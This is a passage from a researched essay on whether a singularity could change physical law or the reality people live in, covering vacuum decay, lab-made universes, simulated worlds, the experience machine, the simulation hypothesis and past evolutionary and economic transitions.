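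Coleman and De Luccia had wondered whether the new vacuum inside a bubble formed by vacuum decay might in time support structures "capable of knowing joy". Their calculations ruled this out if our vacuum has zero energy density, because any lower vacuum would then have a negative density, and gravity would make the space inside the bubble collapse within microseconds or less. But if a cosmological constant causes the accelerating expansion of the universe, our vacuum has a very small positive energy density. A lower vacuum could then escape this collapse, but only if its density fell in the narrow range between ours and zero. Coleman and De Luccia also found that gravity usually makes decay less likely, and can prevent it if the two vacuums differ very little in energy.

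### How stable our own vacuum is

The answer depends largely on the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, the top quark makes the Higgs field's energy curve bend downwards at very high field values. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, put the turning point near 10¹⁰ GeV, about forty million times the field's present value. A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is roughly the energy in a proton's mass. If the curve does bend down there, our vacuum is metastable.

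The vacuum is completely stable only if the top quark's mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider together measure 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV. That suggests a metastable vacuum, but the mass they measure directly is not quite the one in the stability formula. Baer and Barger report that some estimates of the mass in the formula lie within about one standard deviation of the limit, while another lies 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also finds that the measurements fall close to the boundary and do not rule out stability. In *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024), Hiller, Höhne and colleagues estimate that physicists could settle the question, within the Standard Model, by measuring the top quark's mass and the strength of the strong nuclear force two to three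 times more precisely.

Even a metastable vacuum would last a very long time. In *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) calculated a lifetime of 10¹⁶¹ years and were 95% confident that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. These lifetime estimates assume that no undiscovered particles affect the Higgs field. According to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025), heavier unknown particles might make the vacuum completely stable.

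In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that cosmic rays had already collided at much higher energies than any accelerator was likely to reach, without destroying the vacuum. A civilisation that wanted to destroy it would therefore need to do something that chance collisions had not done, such as pushing the Higgs field over the barrier throughout a small region at once. Nobody knows how to do this, though no known law forbids it.

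If engineers succeeded in triggering vacuum decay, they would change every effective law that chemistry depends on. The deeper laws would be the same on both sides of the bubble's wall, because the energy curve, the rules of tunnelling and general relativity together determine what happens there. The change would therefore fall short of the fourth degree on the four-degree scale. It would be a major change of the third degree if people could choose a vacuum and live in it, but the decay would kill the engineers before they could notice that it had worked.

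### Making a new universe

Krauss and Starkman mentioned creating a new universe as a possible escape from a cooling one. The usual proposal is to make a bubble of higher-energy vacuum, the reverse of vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy vacuum forms. Gravity inside the higher-energy bubble repels, so the space within it can expand enormously in a fraction of a second. Cosmologists call this expansion inflation, and many think our own universe began with something like it.

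General relativity allows a universe to grow in a laboratory without taking up any room there, so it need not crush the laboratory. *How to create a universe* quotes the physicist Alan Guth's explanation that such a universe expands "by the production of new space". It is like a balloon joined to a flat rubber sheet by a narrow neck. However much the balloon swells, an ant on the sheet sees only the neck. To anyone in the laboratory, the neck looks like a black hole.

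*Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory* puts the mass needed to produce a universe at about 10 kilograms, for a false vacuum at an energy scale of 10¹⁴ GeV. That seems surprisingly little, but the difficulty is the density, which at that scale is roughly 10⁵⁹ times that of an atomic nucleus.

Another obstacle would remain however much compression an engineer could achieve. Edward Farhi and Guth proved in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987) that any spherical bubble of false vacuum that grows beyond a critical size must have come from an initial singularity. In physics, a singularity is a place where spacetime begins or ends and the equations stop working. The Big Bang may have been one. An engineer can only start with matter in ordinary space, so could not arrange for spacetime to have begun at a singularity. *The universe out of a monopole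 in the laboratory?* explains that, by this result, a bubble that can start without a singularity is too small to grow into a universe.

The proof builds on a theorem by Roger Penrose and relies on several assumptions. One is, roughly, that no light ray passes through negative energy. This is true in nearly all classical theories of matter but not always in quantum physics. Farhi and Guth also did not know whether a bubble of some other shape could avoid the problem.

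They and Jemal Guven later proposed a way around it. Engineers would make a small bubble, which needs no singularity. According to classical physics, it would expand a little and then collapse. But the equations have another solution, in which a large bubble inflates forever, and quantum mechanics might allow the small bubble to become the large one by tunneling, without passing through the sizes in between. Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski calculated the probability of this by a different method and got a consistent result. According to a cosmology paper published by the National Academies, the known laws probably allow people to make a "child" universe in principle, though this is not settled.

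Later work is less encouraging. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* objects that a small bubble would collapse as soon as it formed, leaving almost no time for tunnelling. *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles* finds that small dents in an expanding bubble grow, so a bubble that starts small enough loses its round shape before it can tunnel. Nobody knows whether such a misshapen bubble could tunnel. *The Generalized Second Law implies a Quantum Singularity Theorem* (2010) argues that a version of Penrose's theorem still holds when quantum effects are included, provided that the law of increasing disorder also applies to horizons such as those of black holes. If so, tunnelling may not get around the original obstacle.

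Even if the engineers succeeded, the new universe would lie behind a black hole's horizon, so no signal from it could ever reach them. It would then pinch off completely, and the black hole, if its mass were 10 kilograms, would evaporate in less than a trillionth of a second. The engineers would see a burst of radiation and could not tell whether they had made a universe or only a small black hole. They also could not move into the new universe or send anything through to continue their work. In the early 1990s the physicist Andrei Linde suggested, half seriously, that the makers might leave a message for the inhabitants by choosing the constants of the new universe's physics, since inflation would stretch any other message beyond recognition.

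Such a universe might have different particles and forces from ours, and so different effective laws, if it settled into a different vacuum. But the same deeper laws would have produced both universes, and nothing would have changed in the makers' own. This proposal is less destructive than vacuum decay but almost useless for gaining control over physics, because the makers could neither inspect nor enjoy what they had made.

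### The physics of everyday life

Both proposals need extreme conditions. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that the laws underlying everyday life are already completely known. He concludes that we have good reason to rule out an easier route, in which a clever arrangement of ordinary matter reveals a force or particle that physicists have missed. His claim covers only the laws at the level of quantum fields, and knowing them does not tell us how economies or brains work.

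Carroll calls these laws the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity. It is an effective field theory, which means it describes what particles do below a chosen energy, called the cutoff, even if we don't know what happens above it. Physicists have tested individual particle collisions up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, so Carroll puts the cutoff there. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle, and even nuclear reactions in the Sun stay below 10⁹ electronvolts.

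Unknown physics above the cutoff can affect what happens below it, through an infinite series of small extra terms in the equations. But these terms normally shrink as powers of the energy divided by the cutoff. For chemistry at 10 electronvolts, that ratio is 10⁻¹⁰, and a term that depends on its square is 10⁻²⁰. Chemistry would therefore look the same whether the deepest theory involved strings or something nobody has thought of.

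This reasoning covers the particles we know, but there might be others. Carroll replies with crossing symmetry, a feature of quantum field theory. If an unknown particle can collide with an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate to produce the unknown particle and its antiparticle. Any particle that affects ordinary matter should therefore turn up in colliders if it is light enough to make. Experiments at a CERN accelerator looked for signs of this in the decay of the Z boson. The result allowed for 2.984 types of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and three are known. So there are no unknown particles lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts that interact with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, although trillions pass through your body every second, only about one in your lifetime will hit an atom there. Particles too heavy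 for colliders to make may exist, but they would have to be very rare, or astronomers would have noticed their gravity.

A force too weak to notice between single particles might still add up in large objects, as gravity does. Experiments with test masses show that any new force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre is weaker than gravity. A force with a range of a thousandth of a millimetre could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but it would still have only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

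Carroll acknowledges that nobody knows what dark matter is, how gravity behaves near the centre of a black hole, or what happens at energies far above those in colliders. He also lists ways in which his argument could fail. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that it appears in a brain but not in a cantaloupe. Quantum measurements might have hidden patterns, or the world might not be entirely physical. He sees little reason to believe any of these, but does not claim to have disproved them.

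The argument is convincing about ordinary matter at ordinary energies. It would be very surprising if a superintelligence that spent a thousand years redesigning its own chips made one that could switch off gravity. But Carroll defines everyday life by what people typically experience, and a superintelligence might build machines that work far outside that range.

### What past revolutions changed

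Nineteenth-century physicists were confident in Newton's laws, which had succeeded for two hundred years, but relativity and quantum mechanics later replaced them. Someone who expects the Vastening can argue that today's physics will be replaced too, along with its limits on what is possible.

However, the new theories kept almost everything that the old one got right. Einstein's theory of gravity corrects Newton's prediction for the orbit of Mercury by 43 arcseconds a century, roughly the width of a coin seen from a hundred metres away. Engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges, because relativity gives practically the same answers at everyday speeds. Any theory that replaces the Core Theory will have to give the same results in every experiment that the Core Theory has passed.

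Revolutions in physics have also added limits. Nielsen cited the bans on signalling faster than light and on copying an unknown quantum state, both of which came from the theories that replaced Newton's.

The best historical example for the other side is nuclear energy. In the 1860s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, considered only the energy sources known at the time and calculated that the Sun could hardly have shone for more than 100 million years. He was wrong because atoms contain a source he could not have guessed, and within a century people had used it to build bombs. Chemists' predictions about ordinary fuel still held, because the new energy was released under conditions they had never tested.

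Carroll thinks this is less likely to happen again without warning. Nothing in Newton's theory indicated whether it would fail at high speeds, in weak gravity, for antimatter or somewhere else. An effective field theory comes with an energy below which it should work, provided quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold there. Locality means, roughly, that distant events do not affect one another directly. He adds that the last new particle to be used in technology was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947. Most particles discovered since then decay almost at once or barely interact with ordinary matter. Even quantum computers rely on laws known for more than half a century.

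### What unknown physics might permit

The believer can accept all this and still say that unknown physics may permit unknown kinds of control. Physicists agree that their theories are incomplete, and a superintelligence could explore conditions that humans cannot create. An accelerator with magnets like the LHC's has to grow in proportion to the energy it reaches. A ring that reached 10¹⁰ GeV, where the Higgs field's energy may turn downwards, would be about 20 million kilometres round, or fifty times the distance to the Moon, even if the circling particles lost no energy to radiation. A civilisation that could take planets apart might build one, but studying quantum gravity directly would require a ring some 2,500 light years round.

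String theory also lends some support to the idea that the laws could be changed. By a common estimate, it allows around 10⁵⁰⁰ different vacuums, each with its own particles, forces and effective laws. If the theory is true, the constants of nature depend on conditions. But string theory has no experimental confirmation, and its vacuums would be no easier to move between than the ones Coleman and De Luccia studied.

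We don't know all the laws of physics, so we can't rule out such control, but that doesn't make it likely. The undiscovered laws might forbid new things as easily as they allow them. Control over effective laws would also require four things: something adjustable must set the constants, a civilisation must be able to reach it, the change must stay within bounds, and the people who make it must survive. If each of these had an even chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen, and we have no evidence that the chances are that good.

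Undiscovered physics may be hard to use for the same reasons it is hard to detect. There is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, and it passes through us constantly, but no one has detected any effect from this. If dark matter interacts too weakly for our instruments to register, tools probably can't manipulate it either. Physics at extreme energies is a partial exception because a larger machine could reach those energies, but whatever it produced might not last long enough to be useful.

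The believer's case would be much stronger if physicists found that a supposed constant of nature had different values at different times or places. The constant would then probably depend on something that varies, and someone might learn to change that thing. Physicists have looked for such differences in light from distant galaxies, in atomic clocks and in the natural reactor at Oklo that Dyson relied on. Some have reported small variations, but none of the reports has held up well enough to convince most of their colleagues.

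## Living in designed and simulated worlds

If simulated minds have experiences, programmers could change the laws those minds live under without changing the deepest laws of physics. They could move the minds into a world like the landscape where things fall upwards.

Programmers could also hide some real limits from the people inside a simulation. A traveller could cross a simulated galaxy in one second of her own time, because moving her only means changing the numbers that record her position. If the computer needed an hour to work out the new scene, it could pause her mind for that hour and she would notice nothing. But if it paused her until a friend's answer arrived from a computer near another star, the answer would seem instant to her while years passed for everyone else.

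### Bostrom's plastic world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if superintelligence went well. He imagines a civilisation at technological maturity, with close to the maximum possible control over nature. Its world would be "plastic", meaning that its people could reshape their surroundings almost at will. They might also have what he calls autopotency, which *New Book Summary* defines as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states. An autopotent person bored by a long journey could switch off the boredom, or even the capacity for it.

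Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains why Bostrom thinks a "plastic" world would trouble people more than losing their jobs. When machines do all paid work, people can still improve themselves by exercising, studying and practising the piano. In a plastic world, tiny robots could strengthen your body while you slept, and an AI could edit a new language directly into your brain. People would no longer need effort to get anything, even self-improvement.

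Bostrom is fairly optimistic about such a life. He thinks it could be full of intense pleasure and beauty, and that AI could give people what he calls artificial purpose by setting them engaging challenges. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* mentions another of his suggestions, that a friend might give you a purpose by needing you in particular to do something. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against a loss of meaning. The Arena article objects that humans would not keep their present biology and desires in such a world. Autopotency makes this objection hard to answer, because people who can edit their own desires might soon have minds unlike ours, which would be a change of the second degree.

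Even almost unlimited technology would not make the world completely plastic. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses two limits that Bostrom accepts. Some goods are positional, such as winning a race, which only one runner can do. And people can't all control one another. If you want your neighbour to love you and she doesn't want to, then unless you are a despot, one of you must be disappointed.

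The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* cites the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1977 that as people get richer, more of what they want is positional goods, which are valued because others don't have them. Bostrom replies that some competition is only a failure of coordination, and that people could agree to stop competing. But they may not want to stop all of it. Interest in chess, for example, has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

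### Whether evolution would bring scarcity back

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, thinks Bostrom underrates these limits. Evolution requires only inherited traits that make some individuals reproduce more than others. The first AI system that can copy itself and pass on a stable design will start a lineage. If its copies appear faster than they disappear, their number will grow exponentially. Even minds with no interest in reproducing will then have to compete with this growing population for matter and energy. You can't simply turn a mountain into candy, because many other superintelligences will have plans for it.

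Spreading into space would not help for long. A civilisation that expands in all directions at nearly the speed of light controls a volume that grows with the cube of time. Between years 100 and 200 of the expansion, this volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow about 10³⁰-fold.

Schwitzgebel does not expect the competition to be violent. He notes that evolution often rewards cooperation, and he can imagine superintelligences working together on vast and beautiful projects. He also thinks competition would solve Bostrom's problem of purpose, since there would again be difficult and important things to do.

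The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if nobody can restrain the fastest breeders. Suppose a law made every parent provide for its copies out of its own share of computing power. Someone who made a thousand copies would leave each with a thousandth of that share, and the neighbours would lose nothing. Schwitzgebel guesses that any future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage would restart it. This is plausible at the frontier, where a lineage leaving at almost the speed of light would be nearly impossible to catch, but less so in a settled region where a mature civilisation can watch what happens.

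Ten thousand minds cannot each do what they like with one physical mountain, but simulation could give each of them its own. They would then compete for computing power instead of land. Someone with a secure share of computing power could live in a world that seemed to change however they wished, even if the physical world were crowded.

### Whether virtual things are real

In his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers defends virtual realism, the view that things in a simulated world are real though made of computation. He disagrees with the many people who would call life in such a world an illusion.

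A virtual tree is a pattern of data in a computer. Unlike a tree in a hallucination, it exists and has effects, such as blocking your path or dropping fruit on you. It also doesn't depend on your mind, because it remains in the computer's memory when you look away. It isn't a genuine tree if "tree" means a living plant. But a game of chess in a virtual room is genuine chess, and a conversation there between two people is a genuine conversation.

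Chalmers makes a stronger claim about someone who has always lived in a simulation. He thinks she is right when she says "there is a tree," because she has only ever used the word for simulated trees. Physics describes what an electron does, such as repelling other electrons, but not whether anything lies underneath. If scientists discovered that bits lay underneath, he thinks they should say that electrons consist of bits, just as chemists learned that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen without concluding that there was no water.

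The philosopher Terry Horgan has objected that a simulation would still deceive its inhabitants, who seem to be surrounded by solid things spread out in space. Chalmers concedes that experience seems to present space and colour in a very simple form that a simulation would lack. But physics suggests that our own world lacks that form too. We call an apple red even though its surface only reflects certain light and has no redness exactly as we see it. By this standard, a simulated world is no more deceptive than ours.

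This distinguishes natives of a simulation from immigrants. A woman who enters one at forty learned the word "mountain" from rock, so the first virtual mountain she sees may not be a mountain in her sense of the word. She is deceived only if she believes that it is rock. If she knows she is in a simulation, she has moved to new surroundings, and the meanings of her words may slowly change to fit them. Virtual realism therefore gives a good reason to treat designed surroundings as a change in the reality people live in. But it does not make that reality safe, because whoever owns the computer could alter the mountain or her memory of it, or switch everything off.

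### The experience machine

The best-known case against such a move is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuroscientists offer to connect you to a machine that will give you any experiences you like. You will float in a tank, believing that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do things as well as experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

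Only part of Nozick's argument applies to simulated worlds in general. His machine plays a programme chosen in advance, and the friends in it are not people. In a shared simulation you could make real choices, and a friend you made could be another person who was also free to dislike you. If you stayed loyal to that friend when it meant giving something up, your loyalty would be real. Nozick's third reason still applies, because someone would still have designed everything around you.

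Most people say they would refuse the experience machine. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% said they would not enter it and 13% said they would. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of the people he asked about Nozick's version refused. But they may have refused because they valued reality or because they disliked giving up the life they had.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tried to separate these motives by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to an experience machine by mistake and that the lives they knew were simulated. They could stay connected or disconnect. About two dozen students read each version of the story, and the versions differed only in what the students learned about their real lives.

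| Real life outside the machine | Would stay connected | Would disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 46% | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

When De Brigard asked people to imagine that their lives so far had been simulated, half said they would not leave the simulation, even for a rich artist's life in Monaco. If reality mattered most to nearly everyone, far more should have chosen to leave. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine are largely showing a preference for the status quo.

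His samples are small. Attachment to a familiar life is also not always a bias, since a student who stays connected may be thinking of her mother and friends, who are inside. The version with no information gives Nozick some support too, because just over half were willing to give up the only life they knew for an unknown one because it was real.

Later experiments also found that people's answers depend heavily on the details of the scenario. Weijers described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he was happier, and half in reality, so that neither was his status quo. People divided roughly evenly over which he should choose. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared Nozick's machine with a pill that gave similarly pleasant experiences. Under a third of people would use the machine, but about half would take the pill, so some of the resistance is evidently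 to the tanks and electrodes.

These answers suggest that we shouldn't give too much weight to people's present reluctance to live in a simulation, since it might fade once most of their friends had moved into one. They can't show whether a simulated life would be good for anyone.

### Thought in a world that never resists

A simulation might be more indulgent than Nozick's machine. Holly Elmore, a critic of AI research, has recounted a conversation in which an AI engineer predicted that after the singularity most interactions would be simulated. Each person would live in a private world with simulated companions who wanted whatever that person wanted. Most critics would ask whether anyone could be happy there, but the work of the philosophers Robert Brandom and John McDowell suggests a stranger objection, that the inhabitants would eventually stop thinking.

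Descartes worried that a demon might be feeding him false experiences. Suppose the demon created him a moment ago in an empty void, and he believes he is sitting by a fire. We would normally say that he is badly mistaken. A different reply, associated with James Conant, is that he isn't mistaken, because being mistaken requires having thoughts about the world, and a creature so completely cut off from the world has none.

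Brandom and McDowell offer different accounts of what the creature lacks. According to Brandom, to think that a shirt is green is to take on a commitment within a social practice, where other people can ask for your reasons and point out that you can't also call it red. If no one can hold you to what you say, he thinks, you have no beliefs. McDowell holds that thought depends on perceiving an environment and acting in it more or less competently, as a frog does when it catches flies and avoids predators. Without this, he says, the mind's activity is a "frictionless spinning in the void".

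Neither account excludes thinking machines, but both spell trouble for the private paradise:

1. A being has thoughts only if other people can correct it, or only if it copes with an environment.
2. In the paradise, the companions never hold anyone to anything, and the surroundings give way to every wish.
3. There is therefore nobody to correct the inhabitant and nothing to cope with.
4. So someone who lives there permanently will in time have no thoughts, happy or unhappy.

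Many philosophers would deny the first step, because they think that whether someone has thoughts depends on what is happening in the brain, or in the computer that runs the mind. On Brandom's and McDowell's accounts, two brains could be in exactly the same state while only one was thinking, which is hard to believe.

One can also question the second step. People who love chess would probably ask for opponents who try to beat them, and Bostrom's artificial purpose is a way to restore resistance. Even a world that grants wishes contains facts that people can be right or wrong about. If you wish for tea and get it, you can correctly believe that there is tea in the cup and still be wrong about whether you will enjoy it.

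A virtual realist would object to the third step by saying that simulated companions and surroundings are real enough to count. But this objection makes Conant's reply harder to defend. If a simulated fire can give a person something to think about, it is unclear why the demon's fire can't do the same for Descartes, and the worry that he is badly mistaken returns.

The last step also depends on the word "permanently". People can still think when they dream, presumably because dreams draw on waking life. McDowell allows that a brain that once had a body might retain some capacity for thought through memory. Memory could help an immigrant in this way, at least for a while, but not someone created inside the paradise. Feelings that are not about anything, such as a plain sense of well-being, might outlast thought.

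The argument therefore applies to very few possible worlds, those in which a person is permanently immersed, has only flatterers for company, and is unwilling to ask for a challenge. For anyone who accepts Brandom's or McDowell's views, it is a serious warning about those worlds, and it gives designers a reason to include other people who can say no.

### Whether we are simulated already

If a singularity produces great numbers of simulated people, we may be among them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilisations run simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated. Suppose one civilisation runs a thousand simulated histories, each with as many conscious people as its own. Then 1,000 of every 1,001 people are simulated, and anyone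 without evidence to the contrary should expect to be simulated.

Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, used this idea against Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. He argued that if a singularity is as likely as Chalmers thinks, one has probably happened already, and we are probably among its products. He added that our creators would probably destroy us before we could threaten them. He meant this as a sign that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much. Dainton (2012), in *On singularities and simulations*, also thought it possible or even probable that we live in such a simulation.

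Chalmers answered that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unattended, and collect the statistics afterwards. Most simulated people would therefore live in worlds with no observer to become alarmed. He had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument, and has since put the chance that we are simulated at around 25%.

That figure depends on guesses about how many civilisations survive and what they choose to compute. It also depends on what computers can do, which we know from studying the physics around us. If we are simulated, that physics may be quite unlike the physics outside. But if Chalmers is right about both virtual realism and the odds, there is a fair chance that we have always lived in designed surroundings.

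### Whether undecidable truths rule it out

In 2025, two groups of physicists published arguments that appeared to rule out the idea that we live in a simulation. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that the universe cannot be a simulation because no algorithm could reproduce all of it.

Faizal and colleagues suppose that the final theory of physics consists of a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving results from them. If such a theory is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements in its language have no proof within it. They also use Alfred Tarski's result that the theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, and Gregory Chaitin's result that it cannot settle statements above a certain complexity. They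 think some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact internal state of a black hole. They conclude that nature must contain something that makes these facts true and that no algorithm can supply, so a simulation, which is an algorithm, would leave it out.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replied in December that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about where they lead. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but any laptop can run the game one step at a time.

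Redden describes his short comment as a personal research project, but he is right on this point. To save their conclusion, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that what happens next in nature depends on the answer to an undecidable question. They point out that no algorithm can decide, for every possible quantum material, whether it has a certain energy gap. But this result covers an infinite family of materials, and a simulation of our universe would have to handle only the ones that exist here.

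They also rely on an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer could prove. Chalmers and many others think such arguments fail. A consistent computer cannot prove its own consistency, but humans have no proof of theirs either.

Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, roughly that a computer could calculate whatever any physical process does. He then proves that we might be in a simulation, even one that we ourselves are running, using Stephen Kleene's theorem that a program can work with a complete description of itself. Faizal and colleagues deny Wolpert's assumption, so neither proof can settle the disagreement. No one has yet observed an uncomputable physical process, which favours Wolpert's assumption.

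### How much a simulated Earth would cost

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) asked whether anyone could have enough energy to run the simulation. He used Bekenstein's bound to find how many bits might be needed to describe a region, then applied Landauer's minimum energy to each bit. He assumed a computer as cold as the background radiation of space, about 2.7 K.

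| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Bits | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
| The Earth | Planck length | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | About 3 × 10⁵² J |
| The Earth, at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J |

Simulating the whole visible universe would take about 10³⁰ times the energy it contains. For a full simulation of the Earth alone, storing the starting state would take the energy from converting the mass of roughly 150,000 Suns. Each step of the simulation would take about as much again.

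Vazza based the low resolution on neutrinos that physicists detect after they have crossed the whole planet. These have energies of up to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and at that energy a neutrino's wavelength is 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. He argued that a coarser simulation would contradict the observations, so a simulator could not save effort by simulating the inside of the Earth in less detail, even though nobody goes there. Setting up the simulation would take only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but he calculated that even a black hole used as a computer could not run it fast enough.

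Edge and Brown replied in a 2026 commentary and in an essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, that Vazza had estimated the resources needed for a kind of simulation Bostrom never proposed. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was obviously infeasible. A simulator only has to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd, so it can leave out the Earth's interior and fill in microscopic detail when someone looks. Such a simulator would produce a suitable flash in a neutrino detector without tracking a neutrino through the planet.

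Simulating a world would take far less energy on Bostrom's estimate than on Vazza's. According to *Simulation Inferences*, Bostrom estimated that 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations would be enough, mostly to simulate brains. A hundred billion people living fifty years each, at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 1.5 × 10³⁵. Even if every operation erased a hundred bits at room temperature, Landauer's minimum for 10³⁶ operations is less energy than the Earth receives from the Sun in two seconds. Real computers use far more than the minimum, and simulating the surroundings would take additional energy, but this figure is far below Vazza's.

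According to Edge and Brown, Vazza replies that keeping many people's experiences consistent would quickly become as demanding as simulating the planet once some of them did physics experiments. He has a point, which Bostrom partly conceded. People build devices that depend on unobserved microscopic events and then check the results. When a supercomputer eliminated a trillion cases in the proof about Pythagorean triples, a simulator could not have filled in the right output without doing some equivalent work. But this is only a reason to simulate the chips accurately, not to simulate the rock under them in the same detail.

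In April 2026 Vazza (2026) joked online that the two sides could keep telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and said that he stood by his view. He accepts in his paper that a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. His figures are more useful as a limit on what we or our successors could build under known physics. They make an exact copy of the Earth seem infeasible, but they don't rule out a world with only as much detail as its inhabitants can notice.

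## What earlier transitions, failed predictions and astronomy suggest

Forecasters can also ask how similar events and predictions have turned out, without first explaining how a singularity would work. Evolution and economic history contain several abrupt changes, people have predicted transcendence for centuries, and alien civilisations may have had a singularity long before us. But the forecast depends heavily on which cases are counted as similar.

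### New kinds of thing under old physics

Evolution offers the clearest cases of new kinds of things appearing while the laws of physics stayed the same. Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, observed that no theory requires living things to become more complex over time, yet some lineages have. They suggested that the increase may have come from a few rare events that changed how life stores and transmits information.

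In many of these transitions, things that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger whole. The mitochondria that supply energy in your cells, for example, descend from bacteria that lived on their own. Some transitions also greatly increased the number of possible messages. A monkey with five alarm calls can warn of five things, while someone who knows a thousand words can string ten of them together in 10³⁰ ways. Most of these strings are nonsense, but it is still easy to say something that nobody has said before.

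Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list to seven: the first cells with genes, the genetic code, complex cells with a nucleus, plastids (the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight), multicellular organisms, animal societies with non-breeding workers, and human societies with language. All seven happened with the same atoms and forces. A human differs from a bacterium in far more than speed, so a change of the second degree does not need new physics.

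These transitions were far slower than the event Vinge expected, in which everything might change within a month or two. Life existed for well over a billion years before complex cells appeared. The older forms also survived. Szathmáry notes that one can still regard the Earth as a habitat dominated by bacteria and other cells without a nucleus.

The list also doesn't imply that another transition is coming. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the transitions could easily not have happened, and that there may be no more. Critics also doubt that the transitions on the list belong together. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports their objection that language does not fit, because people who learned to talk did not merge into a larger organism. Szathmáry answers that nobody claimed every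 transition had every feature. That is fair, but if the transitions need not share every feature, it is easy to add AI as the next one.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could soon become a single unit of evolution in the strict sense. This would require children to inherit the partnership as well as the genes. If an assistant learned how to keep its owner healthy, and parents copied its algorithms onto their child's device, natural selection could favour some pairs of person and device over others. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a pair which evolved as one individual would not necessarily think as one, and asks what further organisation thinking as one would require.

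A transition can also begin with an unremarkable change. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which may have spread because joined genes copy themselves at the same time and so compete less with one another. At first this would have looked like a small gain in efficiency, and only later did chromosomes make complicated networks of genes possible. The fact that AI so far looks like a convenient tool is therefore weak evidence that it will never be more than that.

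### Jumps in economic growth

Economic history includes abrupt changes. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of human history into a few eras, each with its own steady rate of growth in world product, the market value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded world product for most of that time, so economists estimate it from population, assuming most people lived near subsistence. For comparison, Hanson included the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared.

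| What grew | Time to double | Speed compared with the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | About 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | About 150 times faster | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 250 times faster | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | About 140 times faster | More than 9.2 |

World product was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his preferred model, the shift from farming to industry was still under way, and the industrial part would overtake the older part only in 2020.

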